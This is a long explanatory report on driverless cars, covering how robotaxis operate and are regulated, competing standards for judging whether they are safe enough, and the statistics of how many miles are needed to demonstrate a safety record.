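# Driverless Cars: What Must Be Shown About Safety Before Deployment at Scale

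## Driverless cars and how they reach public roads

A driverless car is a road vehicle that steers, brakes and responds to traffic by itself, with no person on board or elsewhere whose job is to drive it. Google began work on one in 2009. In 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened the first driverless taxi service for the general public, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. As of the end of 2026, driverless cars carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, several Chinese ones and Dubai. Nearly all are robotaxis, which companies run as fleets and people hail with an app, and hardly any are privately owned.

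### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with the help of warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 car can handle either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car can handle both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road and step in without being prompted. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions and the person may look away, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car also works only in limited conditions, but within them it needs no human, even when something breaks. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person could.

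The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. A good Level 2 system may finish a whole trip without the driver touching the wheel, but it remains Level 2 because its safety still depends on the driver noticing when it goes wrong. Tesla sells private owners such a system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and separately runs a robotaxi service with nobody at the wheel. Crash figures for the supervised product measure how the driver and the system perform together. They cannot show how the system would perform alone, because nobody knows how many of its mistakes would have ended in a crash if the driver had not corrected them.

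### One ride, from request to drop-off

When a rider in San Francisco requests a car through the Waymo app, the app checks that the pickup and destination addresses are inside the service area. This area reflects the car's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and times for which the developer designed the system. The map in the app shows only the geographic part of the ODD. Dense fog or a flooded street can put a car outside its ODD partway through a trip, even on a street it has driven many times.

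An available car drives to the rider with no one inside. It is driven by the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within its stated conditions, without human supervision. Waymo's system uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses; Tesla's relies on cameras. Many times a second, the software works out where the car is, identifies other road users, predicts where each will be in the next few seconds, chooses a path and turns that path into steering and braking commands. When the car arrives, the rider gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps a button.

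Halfway there, a delivery truck blocks the lane. If the software finds no acceptable way round, the car stops and requests remote assistance, which means a person elsewhere gives advice or instructions while the ADS keeps driving. That person looks at the camera images and might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a path, but does not steer the car. Because the helper joins only after the car has stopped, the ADS must handle emergencies, such as a child running into the road, by itself. In California, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis of figures from the state's utilities regulator in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

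If a sensor fails and the automated driving system (ADS) cannot continue the trip safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. Stopping in a parking bay is preferable, but stopping in a live traffic lane can also count. A stop there may minimize risk for the passenger but not for others, for example if the car blocks a fire engine.

If nothing of the sort happens, the car pulls up at the curb, the rider gets out and the car drives off empty. Each of these miles is a rider-only mile, which means a mile on public roads with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger. The name is slightly misleading, because many of these miles have no rider. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the same quarter, up from 41.1% in the quarter before. An empty car can still hit a cyclist, so those miles belong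 in any crash rate that covers people outside the car, but they provide no data on injuries to passengers.

Driverless cars can lose access to roads as well as gain it. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and brought them back in late July. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state starting November 11 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its other markets. Its cars kept operating on surface streets. Crash records from before and after that date therefore cover somewhat different mixes of roads.

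### Who runs driverless services, and how many

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is by far the largest operator in the United States. At the end of October 2026 it was running in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It had roughly 4,000 cars that month. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. In November Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week, up from 400,000 in February. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, gives an average of 3.90 million rider-only miles a week for April to June 2026 and a total of 271.3 million since 2020.

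Waymo's service is less evenly spread than a count of its cities suggests. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for the start of September, which put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but about 100 in Dallas and only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. Hubbard counts about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, perhaps two-thirds of Waymo's national total. Most evidence about driverless taxis at scale in America comes from California, where winters are mild, and from Phoenix.

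The pressure to expand is partly financial. Hong notes that Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, while the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Larger service areas are one way to put more cars to use, and in late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

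Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller than Waymo's and harder to measure. As late as August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin cars appeared to be running without supervision. Tesla's best week through late October totaled 558,000 driverless miles across all its markets, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. On December 2 Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but that figure may include supervised driving, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Its newest vehicle, the two-seat Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals and operates in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on December 10. Texas had 1,107 registered Cybercabs in late November, and riders had logged 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*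 (Hale, 2026). The registered cars may not all be in service.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle with two facing rows of seats and no human controls. In July 2026, it had 105 of these vehicles and carried passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. It began its first airport service in September (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*).

Baidu's Apollo Go publishes the largest totals of the Chinese operators. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that the service had a presence in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the quarter, or about 1.6 million miles a week. Neither figure measures rider-only service alone, because the 30 cities include places such as London, where Baidu is still testing, and the "autonomous" kilometers may include some with a safety driver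 on board. The service is fully driverless in Shenzhen and Dubai, and Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet during the quarter. Two Chinese rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, had also begun driverless services by the end of 2025.

In Europe, the biggest companies are at an earlier stage. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but no permit had appeared by mid-month (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). In Germany, it planned to start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to an August report (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

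### Self-certification and type approval

Part of the gap between America and Europe comes from the way any new car, driverless or not, gets onto the road.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and no federal official has to inspect a car before it goes on sale. After that, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests cars from the market, investigates suspected defects and can force a recall. Regulators wrote most of the standards with human drivers in mind. The standards cover such things as brakes, mirrors and crash protection, but not how well an ADS must drive. NHTSA expects to produce the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without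 Human Controls* (2026).

As a result, federal review is stricter about a missing steering wheel than about the software that does the driving. A company that fits an ADS to an ordinary car with a steering wheel needs no federal approval for that software. Zoox left out the steering wheel and spent years seeking an exemption, which NHTSA granted in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. The agency found the vehicle as safe as an equivalent one that meets the waived standards. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was more guarded about the driving itself. He said NHTSA still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately", and the agency attached extra reporting duties that it can tighten later. Where a company needs permission to carry the public, it comes from states and cities, whose requirements vary widely.

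Europe and much of the rest of the world use type approval. A maker may sell a model only after a public authority, or a testing body that works for it, has examined the design, tested sample vehicles and checked that the factory can keep building them to the same specification. This is fairly simple for a seat belt, but harder for an ADS, because the authority has to judge how the system behaves in traffic when it has little or no driverless record on local roads. The authority therefore relies on documents, audits, simulation and track tests.

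Self-certification lets cars accumulate real-world miles early, but the public shares the risk while they do. Type approval requires the maker to provide evidence before launch, which causes delay, and an authority can still approve a system that later performs badly. Both approaches are also awkward to apply to software, since an update can change how a whole fleet drives overnight, long after the maker certified the car or an authority approved it.

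### Testing, limited service and expansion

Driverless cars reach public roads under three separate permissions: to test with a trained safety driver at the wheel, to run a limited service in a small area with a modest fleet and nobody at the wheel, and to expand to many cities or to private buyers. Arguments about whether the cars are "ready" often fail to distinguish between them.

The demands on the software are lowest during testing with a safety driver, because a person is ready to correct it. Developers mainly need to show that this person is trained, alert and able to override the system at any moment. Once the driver leaves, the automated driving system (ADS) has to handle its own failures, and the evidence has to cover everything it is likely to encounter within its operating domain.

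Operators usually open their service to the public in stages. In Dallas, Waymo began in February 2026 with people from an interest list, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and opened to everyone on August 4, according to that day's post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Public freeway rides there were to come later, after a final stage of driverless testing. In San Diego and Tampa, service began on September 1, and a later post in *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could ride from October 14, after six weeks rather than the six months Dallas had taken. The quicker pace is reasonable if what Waymo learns in one city holds in the next, but that needs to be checked, particularly for snow, floods and local driving habits.

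Expansion needs more evidence than a pilot does, mainly because a larger fleet encounters rare faults more often. In the spring of 2026 Waymo's cars averaged 3.90 million miles a week, and a software recall from the same period covered 3,871 vehicles, so each car drove very roughly 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, a pilot of 50 cars would encounter a dangerous fault that occurs once in 10 million miles about once in four years. The pilot could easily end without encountering it, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist. Waymo's fleet of that spring would encounter the same fault every two or three weeks, and a fleet of 20,000 cars would encounter it about twice a week.

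A flaw in shared software also affects every car that runs it, whereas a careless human driver endangers the people near one car. In July, Zoox had to recall all 105 of its vehicles after finding that they might not detect heavy smoke. The same flaw would have been a much larger problem in a fleet of thousands, though the remedy would still have been a software update.

Some of the evidence needed to justify a larger fleet can't be gathered in advance, because only a large fleet drives enough miles to reveal rare faults. Delay also means more crashes if the cars crash less often than human drivers. The practical decisions are therefore how large each expansion should be and what safety record to require before the next one.

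Selling driverless cars to private owners is a bigger step than expanding a robotaxi service to another city. A robotaxi company can inspect its cars, clean their sensors, and pull the whole fleet off the road within hours. A private owner may put off a repair or drive with a cracked sensor cover, and may live far from anyone who could collect a stranded car. NHTSA's exemption forbids Zoox to sell its vehicles to the public. Tesla has said that Cybercabs may reach private customers by the end of 2026, although Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argues that buyers would not be able to use them at all. Privately owned cars would need separate safety evidence, because every rider-only mile in Waymo's record comes from a professionally managed fleet.

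## How safe is safe enough: the standards proposed

To decide whether a fleet's record justifies a bigger fleet, a regulator needs a standard to compare it with. Three of the proposed standards use a human driver: an average one, a careful and competent one, or an attentive and unimpaired one. Two others come from safety engineering and don't refer to a human driver. One is whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and the other is whether the company could practicably reduce it. A regulator can apply several of these standards at once.

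### Better than the average driver

Positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The idea owes much to an ethics commission that advised Germany's transport ministry in 2017. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the commission's rule that licensing automated driving cannot be justified without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept this as a minimum but think it falls well short of a full test.

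The case for positive risk balance rests on how many people already die on the roads. NHTSA counted 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. If driverless cars took over all those miles and were only 10% safer, nearly 4,000 more people would survive each year. Those people would die under a stricter standard that kept the cars off the road. Positive risk balance also produces a figure that outsiders can check. People usually state it in deaths, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out, although it can also cover injuries and property damage.

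But a total can improve while some people become worse off. In this invented example, human drivers and a driverless fleet each cover 100 million miles on the same streets:

| People injured | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 160 | 80 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Total | 200 | 140 | −30% |

The fleet has a positive risk balance, with 60 fewer people hurt, but walking near it is 50% more dangerous than walking near human drivers. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the same point with real figures for deaths. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads. If robotaxis tripled that number but no occupants died, about 22,600 people would die each year, still far fewer than the current total of around 40,000.

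A defender of the average could answer that most pedestrians are passengers at other times, so the typical person gains on balance. That is a fair reply for people who ride often, but a weak one for a child who walks to school or anyone who can't afford the fare. The example doesn't describe any known fleet. Waymo's own figures, which the British government cites in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), show pedestrian injuries falling along with the rest. But a regulator who saw only the drop from 200 to 140 could not tell whether the fleet helps everyone or endangers pedestrians, so regulators also need a breakdown by type of road user.

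### What the human average contains

The average also includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Distracted driving alone killed 3,208 people in America in 2024, according to NHTSA figures reported by Skeptic. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as unimpaired ones. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the unimpaired rate, and a driverless car that beats the average by 10% still crashes about 30% more often than an unimpaired driver. Its effect on road safety therefore depends on whether it replaces impaired or unimpaired drivers.

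Differences in cars and roads also complicate the comparison. Koopman and Widen imagine a new driverless車 that drives in fair weather on empty city streets, while the human average includes 12-year-old cars, snow and dangerous secondary roads. The type of road can matter as much as the driver. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of highway as on the turnpike.

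They also warn of a "risk subsidy". A company could fit every car with automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and add software that drives somewhat worse than a person would in the same car. If the braking prevents more crashes than the software adds, the fleet will be safer than the average human-driven car, even though the same cars would be safer still with people driving them.

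### Careful and competent, or merely attentive

Britain has chosen a higher human standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads become safer overall. The *Automated vehicles* consultation, published in June 2026, proposes to set the standard at the safety level of such drivers, not above it.

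The phrase has no exact definition. The consultation describes such a driver as one who controls the vehicle, anticipates and reacts to hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts well with other road users, and adapts to road conditions. An average driver may have the skill to do all this but not always take enough care. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise interpretation, a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

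The main advantage of this standard is that an examiner can assess a vehicle's behavior before launch, when there is no crash record. The British government rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because it expects British deployments to be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash statistics would also arrive only after the decision to authorize a vehicle.

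When the Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, consulted on how safe driverless cars should be, they offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. In a later consultation, 56% favored "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Some critics think that standard is too low for a machine that never gets tired. Developers reply that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same words.

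A bigger difficulty is that software can pass every test of ordinary driving and then fail in a way that no careful driver would. This weakens the government's reasoning that the roads will become safer if cars behave like careful drivers. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on with the person trapped underneath. The Act's second aim, safer roads overall, partly addresses this problem because the government must also assess the fleet's performance each year.

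An attentive, unimpaired driver is a narrower benchmark because it covers only the driver's state, not broader judgment. Waymo's version is the NIEON driver, a modeled human who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. This benchmark is harder for a machine to beat than the average human driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Investigators can also use it to ask whether an alert person would have avoided a particular crash.

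Nobody stays perfectly attentive for years, so no real group of drivers has a crash rate that matches the NIEON benchmark. Koopman objects that the model considers a driver's response only once the conflict is visible, so it does not account for a prudent driver slowing down near a chaotic crowd before anyone steps into the road.

The right human benchmark depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Comparison that answers it |
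|---|---|
| Will fewer people be hurt if the fleet replaces today's driving? | The driving it actually replaces, including drunk drivers and old cars |
| Does the software drive better than a person would in the same car? | Human drivers in equally new, equally equipped cars |
| Is a sober person safer riding than driving? | Unimpaired drivers on similar trips |
| Should the car have avoided this crash? | An attentive driver facing the same conflict |
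| Does the car drive well enough to launch where it has no record? | A careful and competent driver, judged on behavior |
| Has any group become less safe? | The rate at which human drivers injure that group |

### Unreasonable risk and practicable reductions

Car engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, without reference to human drivers. This is the definition in ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in vehicle electronics. Under the standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". As Koopman and Widen (2024) describe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, engineers apply this definition by listing the hazards, estimating how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and reducing each risk until none is unreasonable. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers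 systems that work as designed but aren't capable enough, for instance because a sensor's range is too short. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, addresses the vehicle's total risk but leaves the developer to define the acceptable level.

A company can apply this approach before its car has driven a mile. It also lets a regulator act on a specific defect even when the car's safety record is good on average. Zoox's smoke recall, for example, did not require anyone to show that its vehicles crashed more often than human drivers.

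A standard based on "unreasonable" risk sets no fixed level of safety, and a search for individual hazards can miss a poor overall record. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. There might be no specific defect to justify a recall, but the streets would be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers today are older and safer.

In Britain and some other countries, regulators generally require companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This duty continues even after a car is safer than a human driver. If a cheap software change would stop a fleet from driving past stopped school buses, the company should make it, even if the fleet already crashes half as often as people do. A standard that only compares cars with human drivers would not require that change. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016),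 from the American research organization RAND, warned that a standard of "at least as good" might lead makers to build cars only as safe as required.

Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a developer that has run out of affordable improvements could meet the duty with a car that is still less safe than a human driver, unless a regulator also caps the total risk. Much also depends on who estimates the costs. Koopman and Widen think ALARP and the absence of unreasonable risk are closer in practice than they look, because under both the regulator ends up asking whether the company could or should have reduced a particular risk further.

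### Koopman's added conditions

Koopman would keep positive risk balance as a minimum requirement and add others. A car that failed any one of them would be unacceptable, however well it did on the rest.

One condition is that the cars must not shift risk onto an identifiable group, such as pedestrians, children or road workers. Koopman rules out a "substantive" increase, and Britain's draft principles rule out a "disproportionate" one. Both qualifiers are needed because, under a ban on any increase, a few chance injuries in a small group could block a fleet that had made everyone safer.

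Another proposed standard is that the software must not drive negligently, meaning with less care than an ordinarily prudent person would take. If a car runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, its good record elsewhere is no defense, just as it wouldn't be for a human driver. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want such behavior to be vanishingly rare but do not demand that it never happen. That allowance matters for software that drives thousands of cars at once, though Koopman concedes that it is unclear how to count violations across them.

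Recklessness is worse than negligence because a reckless driver knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. The closest equivalent in software is a dangerous choice that someone made in advance. For example, Tesla had to recall a driver-supervised system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen argue that such a design would probably count as an unreasonable risk even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions. They say a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

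They also would not let companies leave out crashes that were someone else's fault. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault. They therefore want two comparisons with human drivers, one for at-fault crashes and one for all crashes.

Koopman's full list also includes conformity with industry safety standards and a requirement that robotaxis not increase total transport deaths, for example by drawing riders away from buses. The requirement on total deaths is harder to justify as a test of a car, since a company can stop its cars from running red lights but has little control over whether people stop taking the bus. The negligence condition has a firmer basis because the law already applies it to people. Koopman accepts that meeting all the conditions might save fewer lives at first.

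### "The Enemy of Good" and the cost of waiting

Extra conditions can delay deployment, and people whom the cars would have saved may die during the delay. Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to estimate how many in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report. They compared allowing sales of the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves's model projects American road deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. Its eight variables include how quickly people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much more people travel, and whether ordinary cars become safer too. They ran it for 500 possible futures. Deploying the cars early saved more lives over 15 years than waiting in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.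 Over 30 years, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best it made little difference, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

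The estimate of 1.1 million lives saved depends heavily on the cars continuing to improve, and very little of it comes from their initial 10% safety advantage. The lives saved in a year roughly equal the deaths expected without the cars, multiplied by the cars' share of miles and by their safety advantage. With 40,000 expected deaths, a 10% share and a 10% advantage, the cars would save 400 lives. With an 80% share and a 90% advantage, they would save 28,800. If they reached an 80% share but their advantage stayed at 10%, they would save 3,200.

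The gap between RAND's two futures also depends on how many people buy the cars. The cars become nearly perfect only about five years apart, so much of the gap comes from the 20-year head start in sales. By late 2026 hardly any driverless cars were privately owned, so that head start has not happened.

Waiting does the least harm if developers can improve the cars quickly without putting many on the road. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, but it now looks less so. Waymo's research, as cited in *Automated vehicles*, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million rider-only miles, about the distance Americans collectively drive in nine minutes. If that result holds up, a developer has made very large safety gains with a tiny share of the country's driving. But Waymo ran a managed fleet on selected roads, whereas Kalra and Groves modeled cars that consumers would use much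 more widely.

Critics also doubt that improvement will be steady, since a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it. Koopman and Widen object to exposing people on the road today to extra danger for the sake of people who may benefit later. This objection applies most clearly to RAND's 2016 commentary, which suggested that cars slightly worse than human drivers might save more lives in the end if early use helped them improve. The 2017 report assumes that the cars are already 10% safer when they go on sale, but RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for verifying that margin.

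Early crashes could also damage trust. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that people will judge each serious crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the cars no credit for crashes that never happened. Kalra told RAND that a backlash over one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She said the right threshold probably lay somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. So far the damage has been narrower. Cruise suspended its operations after the 2023 crash, amid anger over both the crash and how little the company had disclosed, while Waymo kept expanding.

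## How many miles it takes to prove a safety record

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers requires comparing their crash rates. A large fleet can drive enough miles within months to compare rates of minor crashes. Comparing death rates takes far longer, because Americans drive roughly 92 million miles for each person killed on the road.

### The zero-event rule

If crashes of some kind happen at a constant average rate of r per mile, and one crash does not affect the chance of another, the number of crashes in n miles follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The expected number of crashes is r × n, and the chance of having none is e^(−rn).

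A clean record is good evidence only if a dangerous fleet would have been unlikely to produce it. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less. If events happen at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which equals 0.05 when rn = ln 20, or about 3. So to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a fleet must drive about 3/r miles without an event. For the American rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles.

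This means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would drive that far without a death only one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that the cars are safer than people. A single death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

Real crashes are not fully independent, since a flood or a faulty map can cause several in one day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models software failures that come in runs and finds that longer runs require more testing to reach the same confidence.

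### RAND's three questions

This argument became well known through Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from a time when Google's entire fleet was 55 cars. They asked three questions about deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, using the human rates for 2013:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
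| that the rate is no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the cars' own rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the cars are 20% better than human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, regardless of how many miles that takes. Safer cars have fewer deaths per mile, so measuring their death rate takes longer.

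Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before sale, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Their conclusion still holds for evidence gathered before launch, but miles now accumulate much faster after launch. Waymo's fleet drives as far in less than six weeks as the 100 cars would in a year.

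### When the cars are safer but not perfect

Any large fleet will eventually have deaths, so the more realistic test allows for some. It also has to account for power, the chance of detecting that a safer fleet is safer. Kalra and Paddock first calculated that 5 billion miles would be enough for cars that are 20% safer, but at that distance the power is only 50%, so the test would miss the improvement half the time. Raising the power to 80% increased their figure to 11 billion miles.

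The calculation starts from m, the number of deaths expected at the human rate over the whole distance. If the fleet's true rate is a fraction s of the human one, its expected number is sm. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. To pass at 95% confidence, the fleet must have no more than about m − 1.645√m deaths. To have an 80% chance of passing, its own expected number must lie 0.842 standard deviations below that line. Putting the two conditions together gives

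√m = (1.645 + 0.842√s) / (1 − s)

For cars that are twice as safe, s is 0.5, so √m is 4.48 and m is about 20. Dividing by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 1.84 billion miles. The formula treats the counts as bell-shaped, which is only roughly true when they are small. Exact Poisson probabilities give these results:

| True safety of the fleet | Miles needed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Most deaths the fleet can have and still pass |
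|---|---|---|---|
| 20% safer | 12.9 billion | 141 | 121 |
| Twice as safe | 1.78 billion | 19.4 | 12 |
| 80% safer | 578 million | 6.3 | 2 |

The first row is higher than RAND's 11 billion miles because RAND's formula uses the fleet's smaller standard deviation in both conditions. This causes little error with a hundred deaths, but the formula fails with only a few. For cars that are 80% safer, it would give 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

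The largest driverless record, Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, is not yet long enough for any of these tests. It would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a test on deaths and doesn't report them separately. The total grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, based on Waymo's March figure.

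At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027, 1.78 billion in early 2034 and 12.9 billion in about 2089. If the company gets its 20,000 cars and each still drives about 1,000 miles a week, they will cover about a billion miles a year, and the longest of the three tests will take roughly 12 years instead of 63.

### Changing software, new places and a moving benchmark

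All of this assumes that the system and the roads stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them. Robotaxi software changes too often for any one version to accumulate enough miles. If a company replaced its software twice a year and drove 50 million miles a quarter, each version would have about 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the version's death rate was below about 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate.

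Waymo therefore pools the miles from all its releases, noting that research on automatic emergency braking also pools different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a fair way to find out how many crashes the fleet has avoided so far, but a weaker guide to a release that went out last week, which may account for 1% of the miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calls each release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk".

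New cities raise the same difficulty. About 89% of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and roads differ a good deal even among those three. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers in San Francisco have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Waymo has also driven too few miles on freeways for a comparison, and its published results cover only surface streets.

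Insurers have long had to decide how much one group's claims should affect another group's price. Jang applied their method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Each area's own record received a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46, and the rest of the estimate came from what the areas had in common. The data included crashes of every severity. Deaths are rarer, so an area's own record would receive much less weight in an estimate of deaths.

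The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock noted that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.10 in 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than that year's overall rate. A fleet with no deaths would need 217 million miles to beat the 2021 rate and 294 million to beat the 2026 rate, so 271 million miles without a death would be enough for the first comparison but not the second.

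The required mileage also depends on whose deaths the benchmark includes. Motorcycles account for 0.7% of American miles but 16% of deaths, according to TRIP. For people inside passenger cars, the 2024 rate was only 0.78 deaths per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet would need to drive 384 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

### Counting what was known beforehand

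RAND's method uses no prior knowledge of the cars beyond how far they have driven. Engineers usually know more, from design reviews and tests of backup systems. With Bayesian statistics, they can use that knowledge to estimate the cars' safety before the driving starts, then update the estimate as miles accumulate. But a conveniently optimistic initial estimate can determine much of the result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to limit that danger by asking an assessor for only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Their method then assigns the remaining 10% to the death rate that most weakens the case for safety. With no deaths so far, that is a rate just above the human one, because much deadlier cars would soon have killed someone.

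The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the cars' favor and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. Improving the odds by that factor of 2.1 takes 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles by the same method, well above RAND's 275 million.

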